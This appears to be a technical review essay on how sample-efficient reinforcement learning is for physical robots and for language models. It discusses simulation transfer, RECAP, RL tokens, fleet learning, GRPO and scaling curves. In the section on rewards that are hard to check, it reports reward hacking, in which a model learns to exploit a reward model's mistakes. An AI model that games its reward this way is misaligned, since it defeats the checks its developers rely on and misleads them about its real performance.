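$$\beta_\pi\, q^M$$

where $\beta_\pi$ is the policy's step size. With $q = 0.9$, one update leaves 90% of the error and 20 updates leave 12%. In the experiments, policies that updated at every critic step failed to improve on any of the three robots, even with a buffer of collected data. With slower updates, all three improved. The arm reached an almost perfect success rate after about ten minutes, including the time for resets.

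The amount of variety in simulation also affected transfer. The walking policy did about equally well in simulation whether it trained with 128 randomised copies or 8,192, but the version trained with 128 was less stable on the real robot. Testing only in simulation can therefore miss a poor choice of training conditions.

These results are encouraging for the fourth premise, since ten minutes is a practical amount of robot time. But people still had to reset the robots and keep them safe. The walking test is also weaker evidence than the other two, because the researchers limited the speeds the robot practised in simulation to leave it something to learn.

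Multi-fidelity policy gradients combine the two sources of data in another way. Xinjie Liu, Cyrus Neary and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. It estimates each policy update from a few real attempts and many simulated ones:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(X_i - c\,Y_i\big) + c\,\bar Y$$

An inaccurate simulator can still reduce the number of real attempts an agent needs. One method starts with the gradient estimate from each real attempt. It then takes the estimate from a matching simulated attempt, subtracts the average over many further simulated attempts, multiplies the difference by a weight, and subtracts the result from the real estimate. This correction averages zero, so the simulator's errors don't bias the gradient. It reduces noise if real and simulated attempts tend to go well or badly together. With a correlation of 0.9, the best weight and unlimited simulation,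 the variance falls to $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19%, of its original value, so the agent needs about a fifth as many real attempts. With a correlation of 0.5, it still needs three-quarters as many. The method was tested with one simulator standing in for the real world.

### Simulated or real experience

In his 2026 essay *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder argues that simulation is how reinforcement learning will become part of ordinary robot training. He bases this on the history of language models, which first learned to imitate text and then became more reliable through reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. In his view, robot learning is still at the imitation stage. Robots that learn only by imitation make too many mistakes, and people can't correct every robot on every new task.

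Vedder proposes turning real scenes into simulations, training a policy in them, and transferring it to the robot. He expects to use conventional physics simulators rather than learned models, and says he has "a high degree of confidence" in the approach. World Labs, which bought a robotics simulation company in July 2026, makes a similar case in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), describing how to turn one physical task into many variations for training and testing. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its point about testing is sound because a developer can repeat a simulated failure exactly.

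In his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*, the roboticist Sergey Levine argues that simulation and other substitutes for real robot data can supplement real experience but not replace it. He compares them to a spork, which does the job of neither a spoon nor a fork very well. In his view, substitute data help only with behaviour that works in both the substitute setting and the real one. A more capable network is also better at telling the two settings apart, so it may learn a separate behaviour for each. Developers can hide the differences, for example by blurring the images, but that also removes information the robot could use.

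Imbue's 2023 interview *Sergey Levine, UC Berkeley* discusses an old warning that simulation is "doomed to succeed". A method can do well in a simulator because the simulator leaves out whatever would have made it fail. Similarly, As and colleagues argue that robots will have to keep learning in the real world as their tasks become more complex, because no simulator is perfect.

The evidence so far supports combining simulation with real-world experience. Ace's policy reached professional level without practising on the real robot, which counts against the strongest form of Levine's view. But its developers needed real matches to learn how professionals play and where their simulated physics was wrong. The arm that As and colleagues trained couldn't grasp reliably after simulation alone, but it needed only minutes of real practice.

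Neither result tests Vedder's proposal in an ordinary home. A camera can record the shapes and colours in a kitchen, but not the weight of a closed jar or the stiffness of a drawer, which can be measured only by pushing on them. An accurate simulation of that kitchen would therefore require some physical interaction with the objects in it, or good guesses based on similar objects.

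## Learning on real robots from demonstrations and pretrained policies

A robot that starts with random movements may practise for years without plugging in a cable. If it first learns to copy people, it usually gets the plug close to the socket and has only the last few millimetres to learn by trial and error. Du and colleagues proved that, in an extreme case, watching an expert removes an exponential search. Developers of real robots use the same idea, with prior data ranging from one demonstration to tens of thousands of hours.

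### From months of practice to minutes

Early systems needed far more practice. For QT-Opt, which Dmitry Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google described in 2018, seven robot arms spent months making about 580,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins. A hand-written script made the first attempts and succeeded in 15% to 30% of them, so the search didn't start from random movements. A policy trained with a form of Q-learning on only the recorded grasps then picked up unfamiliar objects 87% of the time, and another 28,000 grasps with the learned policy raised this to 96%. The bins made practice easy because dropped objects fell back in, which reset the scene, and the program could check each grasp by comparing pictures of the bin.

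In 2022, Laura Smith, Ilya Kostrikov and Sergey Levine taught a four-legged robot to walk from scratch in about 20 minutes, a third of the time DayDreamer took. At 20 decisions a second, that is at most 24,000 samples. They used a version of SAC with 20 updates per sample and no demonstrations. As with DayDreamer, they could compute a reward from the robot's own sensors at every step, whereas a robot learning to plug in a cable may get no reward until the plug goes in.

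Jianlan Luo and colleagues designed SERL (2024) for tasks with such rare rewards. It starts with about 20 demonstrations and draws half of each training batch from them, so the critic trains on successes from the beginning. Its successor, HIL-SERL, also lets a person take over during practice and learns from the corrections. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compiles published figures for both systems and for RL-100, a 2025 system that uses demonstrations but no live corrections.

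| System and task | What varied between attempts | Demonstrations | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL, inserting a circuit board | Arm's start, within 10 × 10 cm | 20 | 20 minutes |
| SERL, routing a cable | Arm's start, within 20 × 20 cm | 20 | 31 minutes |
| HIL-SERL, clipping a cable | Object's position, within 4 cm and 10° | 20 | 1.25 hours |
| HIL-SERL, fitting a furniture panel | Arm's start, within 8 cm and 1° | 20 | Up to 2 hours |
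| RL-100, juicing an orange | Orange's position, within a 29 × 20 cm tray | 109 | 31.5 hours |

The short times partly reflect how little changed between attempts. Ankile and colleagues used HIL-SERL to train a simulated robot to fit a square nut onto a peg. The robot succeeded 94% of the time when the nut started within a 0.5 × 11.5 cm strip and the peg never moved. When the nut could start anywhere in a 23 × 51 cm area and the peg moved too, it succeeded 2% of the time, even with human corrections.

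Ankile and colleagues noticed that failures cluster at certain starting positions. For one policy with an 86% success rate, a quarter of the positions accounted for 95% of the failures. Their method, Mulligan, returns objects to the positions where the policy last failed and uses the remaining attempts for positions it hasn't tried. They combined it with a critic that picks the best of several proposed actions. On three real tasks with widely varying object positions, the final success rate was 10 to 34 percentage points higher than with ordinary training on corrections. A person still placed the objects and supervised every training attempt.

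For simple tasks, one demonstration can be enough. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Sigmoid-Bounded Entropy for Real-World Robot Learning*, modified SAC so that the demonstration pulls the policy back only when its actions differ a lot from the recorded ones. They trained an arm to push a cube, a wheeled robot to push a ball into a goal, and a four-legged robot and a humanoid to weave around boxes. Each robot used a single camera and succeeded in all ten test trials, and the learned policies took on average 41% fewer steps than the demonstrations. Ten trials is a small test, since a policy that fails a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of passing all ten. The tasks were also short and coarse, and the policies chose only speeds and directions, not individual joint movements.

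### Why copying people is not enough

One problem with collecting more demonstrations instead of using reinforcement learning is that small errors compound, as they do in a learned model's predictions. A mistake can take the robot into a situation no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that the expected loss in performance from such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length.

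The usual remedy is to let the policy act and have people correct it in the situations it reaches, as in the DAgger method. This teaches the robot to recover from mistakes, but it is still copying people. *FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting limit the "imitation ceiling".

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) roughly measures that ceiling. On five tasks, robots trained on demonstrations and corrections succeeded 81.0% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for people operating the same kind of robot by remote control. The ceiling isn't strict, because the robots did better than people on three of the five tasks. One possible reason is that the training used corrections only from successful attempts, which removed some of the people's mistakes.

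Reinforcement learning can go beyond the demonstrations, but it can also damage a policy that already works. Zhang and colleagues describe an unstable Q-function causing robots to lose skills early in training, similar to the downward spiral that As and colleagues found after training in simulation.

### RECAP: labelling actions as better or worse than expected

Many newer systems start from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained its VLA on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, introduced RECAP, a method for improving this model through practice. It works as follows:

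1. The robot attempts the task, and a person sometimes takes over to correct it. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. Every time step costs 1 point and a failure costs a large penalty. The return from any moment in a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps remaining.
3. A value network learns to predict this return from the images and the instruction. Its targets are the returns that the robot actually obtained, with no bootstrapping.
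4. For each action sequence, the program calculates the advantage, which measures how much better or worse things went than the value network expected.
5. The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, with an extra input that says "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". When the robot works, this input always says positive.

The advantage over $N$ steps is

$$A = -N + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

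where $V(o_t)$ is the predicted return from the observation at time $t$. Suppose the network predicts that folding a shirt will take another 300 steps. If it predicts 220 more after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 220 + 300 = 30, so the robot is ahead of schedule. If the robot crumples the shirt and the prediction is 400, the advantage is −150. Actions above a threshold set for each task receive the positive label. People's corrections always receive it, although people sometimes make mistakes too.

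Filtering the policy's behaviour by this label shifts it towards better actions. Suppose the recorded robot pulled a sleeve in 80% of attempts and lifted it in 20%. If 10% of pulls and 60% of lifts earned a positive label, then 8% of all attempts were positive pulls and 12% were positive lifts. A policy conditioned on a positive label would therefore lift the sleeve 60% of the time. But the policy can't learn a movement that neither the robot nor a person has tried.

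Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) give fuller results in the conference version of the paper. The tasks take 5 to 15 minutes each.

| Task | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, without corrections | 50% more successes per hour, with over 90% of attempts succeeding |
| Assembling boxes | Two rounds of 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections | Successes per hour fell in the first round and doubled in the second |
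| Avoiding one error in folding a T-shirt | Two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections | 97% success from a starting position that often caused the error |
| Making espresso and folding varied laundry | Unaided attempts and corrections | More than twice as many successes per hour, and about half as many failures |

The final policies succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on every main task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. On T-shirts and shorts, PPO and a method that imitates high-advantage actions more strongly did much worse when trained on the same practice data.

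The practice took a manageable but not trivial amount of robot time. One round of box attempts would have taken 160 robot-hours if every attempt had run to the ten-minute limit used in testing. The researchers trained a separate policy for each task and tested it in the setting where the robot had practised.

### RL tokens: editing a frozen model's actions

RECAP retrains the whole model, which is slow when only one part of a task needs improvement. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) keeps the VLA fixed and trains two much smaller networks to correct it.

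They first recorded 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations per task and adapted the VLA to them. They also trained an add-on network to compress the VLA's internal description of the scene into one short list of numbers, the RL token. A second network reconstructed the original description from the token, so the token had to contain the important information.

During practice, the VLA proposes a short sequence of actions, and a small actor outputs an edited version. The critic estimates the value of the edited sequence. The actor's training minimises

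$$-Q(x,a) + \beta\,\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the RL token plus readings from the robot's joints, $\tilde a$ is the VLA's proposal and $a$ is the edited version. The first term rewards changes that the critic values, and the second penalises large changes. In some training examples, the program hides the proposal from the actor so that it can't simply copy it.

The method also shortens the part of the task that RL handles. The VLA picks up the cable and brings it to the socket, and then a person hands control to the actor for the hardest 5 to 20 seconds. The robot makes 50 movements a second and the actor chooses them ten at a time, so it makes 25 to 100 decisions. Seohong Park thinks one-step Q-learning doesn't yet scale beyond about 100 meaningful decisions, a limit that RL tokens mostly stay within.

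In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), online reinforcement learning cut the median length of the critical part of Ethernet insertion from 228 steps with the original model to 66, or from about 4.6 seconds to 1.3. The median for people operating the robot remotely was 146 steps. Training used 15 minutes of robot data, which took two hours to collect, including resets and other overhead. The robot learned to press and wiggle the connector slightly when it didn't go in at once, which none of the demonstrations showed. On a harder task, driving a tiny screw, success rose from 20% to 65%.

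Removing parts of the system shows how much the pretrained model contributed. Performance fell most when Xu and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the VLA's proposals. Replacing the RL token with features from an ordinary image-recognition network halved the number of successful insertions per minute. HIL-SERL, which doesn't use a VLA, failed to learn the Ethernet task from the same amount of data. Xu and colleagues attribute this to HIL-SERL choosing one action at a time, which made the task hundreds of decisions long.

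*Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (2026) reports that adapting a VLA by updating one block of the network can work about as well as updating all of it. *eRLT* (2026), which builds on RL tokens, used only 80 to 90 real attempts for each of two cable-insertion tasks, again with people assisting.

### Pooling experience from 96 robots

Another way to get more practice is to use more robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) calls its approach Collective Experience Learning. The researchers first trained a VLA on demonstrations and corrections for each task. The robots then practised without further corrections while people labelled the results and reset the scenes.

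The policy learned only by imitating successful attempts, but failures determined which parts of those attempts it trained on most. When a robot failed to put the lid on a box, for example, the program took up to three seconds of observations from just before the attempt ended. It then searched the successful attempts for the ten most similar moments and trained the policy on those more often.

The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots of the same model that hadn't collected any training data. In the table, "people" means operators controlling the robots remotely.

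| Task | Robots in training | Demonstrations only | With corrections | After fleet practice | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Plugging in a phone charger | 16 | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

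Training with smaller fleets sometimes made the policy worse. With eight robots, success fell from 81.7% to 75.0% on stool assembly and from 79.2% to 70.8% on phone packing. With 16 robots, success on phone packing rose to 86.7%, but only when failures guided the training; imitating all successes equally gave 64.2%. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so a larger fleet also produced more data, and the experiment can't show whether the policy benefited from the variety of robots or just from more attempts.

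The study also compared its method with its own versions of RECAP and RL tokens. These averaged 85.8% and 85.0% over the five tasks, compared with 97.3% for fleet practice. However, they had much less data. For phone packing, RECAP had 458 new attempts plus earlier data, and the RL-token method had about 40 attempts on one robot, while the 96-robot run collected 9,834 attempts. The results show that a large fleet can produce very reliable policies, but they don't show that the study's algorithm is better than the other two.

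### Does imitating successes count as reinforcement learning?

Like ordinary imitation, the fleet method trains the policy with a supervised update and has no value function. When the only reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this update does almost the same thing as the basic policy gradient, in which failed attempts have a return of 0 and so don't change the policy. *Learning from Fleet Experience* proves that imitating fresh successes moves the policy in the same direction as the policy gradient. In practice, the program also reuses older attempts and gives some moments extra weight, so the match isn't exact.

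Collective Experience Learning therefore counts as reinforcement learning in the broad sense of learning from reward by trial and error, but it has no way to assign credit within an attempt. If a robot drops a charger, picks it up again and finishes the job, the successful recording includes the drop. RECAP can label the drop as worse than expected, and a critic can learn that it delays completion.

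These methods provide little evidence that bootstrapped Q-learning works on long tasks. RECAP fits its values to observed returns, and the fleet method doesn't learn values. The RL token method does bootstrap, but only over short stretches and close to a policy that already works. Because these methods mostly avoid the conditions that make training unstable, their success is consistent with the third premise, that deep reinforcement learning may not settle on a good policy.

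### Resets, labels and the supply of robot data

Practice takes longer than the recorded robot time suggests. In the Ethernet experiment, the robot spent one-eighth of the two hours collecting data. Ankile and colleagues took about 5.2 hours to run 200 cable-routing attempts, which produced 104 minutes of recordings. In the 96-robot run, an average of 65 robots were moving at any moment outside the lunch break. Faults interrupted a robot somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes but took up only 1.3% of robot time, so most of the idle time must have come from resets and other pauses.

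More robots also create more work for people, who had to judge each of the fleet's attempts, about 24 a minute, and reset the scene for the next. Xu and colleagues suggest that learned reward models could take over some of the judging. Resets are harder to automate, because a robot that can't yet pack a phone box reliably may not be able to unpack it either.

Demonstrations are slow to collect too, since someone has to operate the robot throughout. For DROID, a public dataset released in 2024, 50 people took a year to collect about 350 hours of demonstrations in 564 scenes. Companies have far more data. Generalist, a robotics company, said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week.

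Robots that do useful work could supply data as a by-product. The 96 robots logged about 660 robot-hours in one working day, and at that rate they would reach 10,000 hours in about 15 working days. With an operator ready to step in, Ankile and colleagues' robots completed 98% of their tasks even while the policy was still learning. But thousands of recordings of robots handling the same phone box may teach a robot little about loading a dishwasher.

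### New objects and new homes

A policy that is reliable on a practised task may not be reliable elsewhere. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports that π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, moved the researchers' own robot towards the right objects but failed to grasp them when used without further training. Training on demonstrations of picking up objects mostly fixed the grasping, but the robot then followed instructions less well and its success at placing objects fell to 0%.

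VLAs are also sensitive to changes in a scene's appearance, its layout and the robot's starting position, according to *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026). The paper cites studies in which reinforcement learning improved performance under unfamiliar conditions, so this training doesn't necessarily reduce the range of conditions a policy can handle.

The real-robot results cover only some kinds of novelty. QT-Opt picked up unfamiliar objects, but always from a bin. The fleet policies worked on new robots of the same model, doing the same five tasks. Mulligan varied the objects' starting positions but not the rooms. The two hours of laundry folding come closest to the original problem, but results from one home aren't enough to estimate how often the robot would succeed in others.

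### How much of the original diagnosis survives

These systems show that deep reinforcement learning can work with few enough samples to be useful on a physical robot. A policy that already partly works can become faster than the people it learned from after minutes or hours of practice. Even without such a policy, a robot can learn to walk in 20 minutes.

The answer is less clear if the pretraining data count. Physical Intelligence's robots use 50 commands a second, so 10,000 hours of demonstrations come to 1.8 billion steps. Those hours are about 11 times the playing time DQN needed for one Atari game, and one robot working without a break would need nearly 14 months to collect them. But this total treats general experience as practice for a single task. Spread over 1,000 tasks, it comes to ten hours per task. Even so, the demonstrations show the robot what to do at every step, so learning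 from them is not evidence that trial and error alone has become efficient.

The fourth premise, that robots collect samples slowly and at high cost in unstructured environments, has held up better. RECAP, RL tokens and the fleet still depended on people to judge attempts and reset scenes, and the robots practised tasks that developers had chosen in advance. A stronger test would be to put robots in many unfamiliar homes, have them improve at ordinary chores without anyone labelling attempts or resetting scenes, and measure how often they succeed.

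## Reinforcement learning on language models

Like the robots that improved on a pretrained policy, language models start reinforcement learning with a great deal of prior training. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model is the agent, it has about 100,000 actions to choose from at each step, and its state is the question plus everything it has written so far. There are $10^{5{,}000}$ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, and each leads to a different state, as in Du and colleagues' binary tree. The reward comes only at the end. Under worst-case bounds, such problems are intractable, yet reinforcement learning has made language models much better at mathematics and programming.

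### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the method in detail. The model earns its main reward when a program confirms that its final answer matches the known one or that its code passes a set of tests. It also earns a reward for laying out its answer in the right format, but none for the quality of its reasoning.

The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a policy gradient without a critic. It samples 16 answers to the same question, scores them, and compares each score with the group's average:

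$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so the update reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

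Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, including tokens in false starts that the model later corrected. The algorithm also limits how much one update can change an answer's probability and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 512 answers to 32 questions. This took 5.3 million answers in total, each used once. The model saw no worked examples after pretraining. Its average score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, it began to write longer answers, check its own work and try other approaches. It also mixed English and Chinese, which is one reason DeepSeek added supervised training for the final R1.

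### Why the number of possible answers matters so little

A model that chose tokens at random would produce a particular ten-token answer once in $10^{50}$ attempts. Pretraining removes nearly all of that search, because a model that predicts text well has only about 3 bits of uncertainty about the next token, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely options. Many different wordings also count as correct. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on how often the pretrained model already succeeds.

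The table compares two starting success rates, assuming for simplicity that the rate never changes.

| | 1 in 10 | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 16 answers include a correct one | 81% | 0.0000016% |
| Correct answers expected in 5.3 million attempts | 530,000 | 0.005 |

A model that answers correctly 1 time in 10 can learn from about 26 of the 32 questions in each step. With a model that answers correctly 1 time in a billion, DeepSeek would have to repeat its entire training run about 190 times to expect a single correct answer. The two models have the same vocabulary and number of possible answers.

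*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same explanation: starting from scratch would be nearly impossible in such a large action space, but the pretrained model produces sensible attempts. If the model rarely succeeds at a task, developers can first train it on text that resembles the task, a stage called mid-training.

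The setting also provides almost everything that an unstructured environment lacks. The model can attempt a question 16 times from exactly the same starting point, whereas a robot would need someone to put the cup back 15 times to do the same. A wrong answer causes no physical damage, and checking an answer takes little computation. Because GRPO uses the actual reward instead of bootstrapping, errors in value estimates can't build up over thousands of tokens.

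The method is still sample-inefficient. If each token counts as a sample and R1-Zero's answers averaged only 1,000 tokens, its training took 5.3 billion samples, compared with DQN's 50 million per Atari game.

### How little a pass or fail reveals

In an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimated that reinforcement learning on language models is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less informative than next-word prediction. He starts with the most a model could learn from each token. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. The amount left to learn falls to about 11 bits once the model accounts for how common each token is, and to about 3 once it also uses the context.

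A pass or fail carries at most 1 bit, and only if the model succeeds half the time. For a success rate $p$, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0.47 bits at 1 in 10 and 0.00000003 at 1 in a billion. If an answer takes 10,000 tokens, the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For a task that takes a million tokens, the ratio is about 3 million.

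Experiments support the idea that this training conveys little information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calculates that R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. A small number of adjustable weights should be enough to store so little information. The company's researchers froze an 8-billion-parameter model and trained an add-on with about 3 million parameters. On mathematics problems, this worked as well as training the whole model.

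In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on school word problems from 76% to 91% by training just 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, with reinforcement learning. Supervised training of the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere lists the model's score before this training as 88%, a figure from earlier work. The model may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Still, on a wider set of six benchmarks, training 196 parameters gave 87% of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion.

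Morris and colleagues suggest that so few bits can achieve so much because the reward separates relevant features from irrelevant ones. A worked example doesn't show which of its words were essential, so a supervised learner has to absorb all of them. With a reward, features that lead to success stand out over many attempts, and the rest average out.

The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which its author labels speculative, similarly argues that most of the bits in pretraining help a model predict words unrelated to the task, while every bit of reward concerns success. It notes that training a model to imitate its own successful answers supplies far more bits than reward does but works less well. The post attributes the contrast with Atari to the starting point, since an agent that starts from nothing has to learn everything about the game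 from the few bits that reward provides, while a pretrained model needs only a small correction.

Ord accepts that some bits are more valuable than others and describes his figures as upper limits on what a model could learn. His best guess is that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skills, so progress on the trained tasks will carry over less to others. According to the blog post, skills are likely to be uneven in the same way, and reinforcement learning supplies too few bits to teach a model language from scratch.

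Some researchers have tried to get more feedback from each attempt. *SRPO* (2026) gives feedback on every token by comparing the model's choices with those it would make after reflecting on the attempt. According to the paper, methods of this type match ordinary reinforcement learning with 10 to 100 times fewer updates. Designers can also reward partial progress, but *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) notes that this takes engineering specific to each kind of task.

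### New abilities or more reliable ones

If training makes only a small correction, it may just make a model better at what it could already do. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will usually fail on the first attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

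In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's success rate on the first attempt but slightly narrowed the range of problems the model could solve at all. The same pattern appeared in programming, in problems involving images, and with five other algorithms. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once in up to 1,024 attempts. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

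A model can guess a correct numerical answer, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school word problems, the base model solved 25 of the hard ones and gave at least one valid derivation for 24 of them. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because passing a full set of tests by luck is almost impossible.

By contrast, training a small model on answers written by a stronger one widened the range of problems it could solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning sharpens a model's existing abilities, and that the pretrained model limits what this training can achieve.

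Others report exceptions. ProRL, a 2025 project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks and found solution strategies that the base model lacked. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues in its title, for training that follows a curriculum. Yue and colleagues' longest run in the table also lasted only 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and they left open whether much more training would change the result.

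The distinction between sharpening an existing ability and gaining a new one is partly a matter of degree. Given enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof, so "already able" has to mean able within a practical number of attempts. A model that goes from succeeding once in a million attempts to once in two has, in practice, gained an ability. Reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen existing abilities, since AlphaGo Zero started from random moves. But self-play gave it an evenly matched opponent at every stage, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem doesn't adjust to the model's ability.

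### What more computing power buys

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time finding out how performance grows with training. They measured the average success rate on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training set, and found that it follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

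$R_0$ is the starting success rate, $C$ is the computation used, and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation that gives half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and $B$ is 1. It reaches 40% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 50% with three times as much computation, and 56% with nine times as much.

The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of processor time in their largest run, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. Three repeated runs of their method gave ceilings within about two percentage points of each other. Such regularity is rare in reinforcement learning, where changing the random seed can determine whether an agent learns at all.

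Reaching this result took careful engineering. Some versions became unstable after a few thousand hours. In one early version, the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the performance ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and a larger model also raised the ceiling, but most other changes hardly moved it and mainly affected how fast the model approached it. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation, which again shows how much the result depends on the starting model.

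The forecasts apply to problems like those in training, and mostly to mathematics. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, is more pessimistic about how much computation further progress will take. He estimates from OpenAI's published results that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the scaling data are limited and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

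### Long tasks and rewards that are hard to check

Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can check the answers. For questions with no single right answer, DeepSeek trained reward models, networks that predict which of two replies is better or whether a reply is safe. The model being trained can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used no reward models for reasoning tasks. In the second reinforcement learning stage for R1, it used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led to reward hacking. A network that judges whether a robot has tidied a room properly could have the same weakness.

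Long tasks reduce the information per token further. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take people an hour and a half, and Ord guesses that each attempt used about a million output tokens. A single pass or fail at the end gives very little information about which of those tokens mattered.

Models have still improved at long tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI credits its work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, so the result doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects the model to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended real-world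 tasks.

### Learning an unfamiliar game in few actions

All the training described so far changes a model's weights. A language model can also learn without changing its weights, because it reads a record of what has happened so far before it chooses its next action. If pressing a button opened a door ten moves ago, the model can find that in the record and use it. This in-context learning takes effect after a single observation, but it is lost when the record is removed.

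ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests this kind of learning. It consists of turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it. The games require only very basic knowledge, and people can solve all of them. The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions it needs. To set the standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

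Frontier models scored under 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that it was the first model to reach 100%, but Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) notes that this score also came from the adapted setup.

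The two setups differ mainly in memory. On the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the adapted one also keeps its private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. An agent that learns within its context loses what it has learned when that record is discarded, which can greatly reduce its score. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

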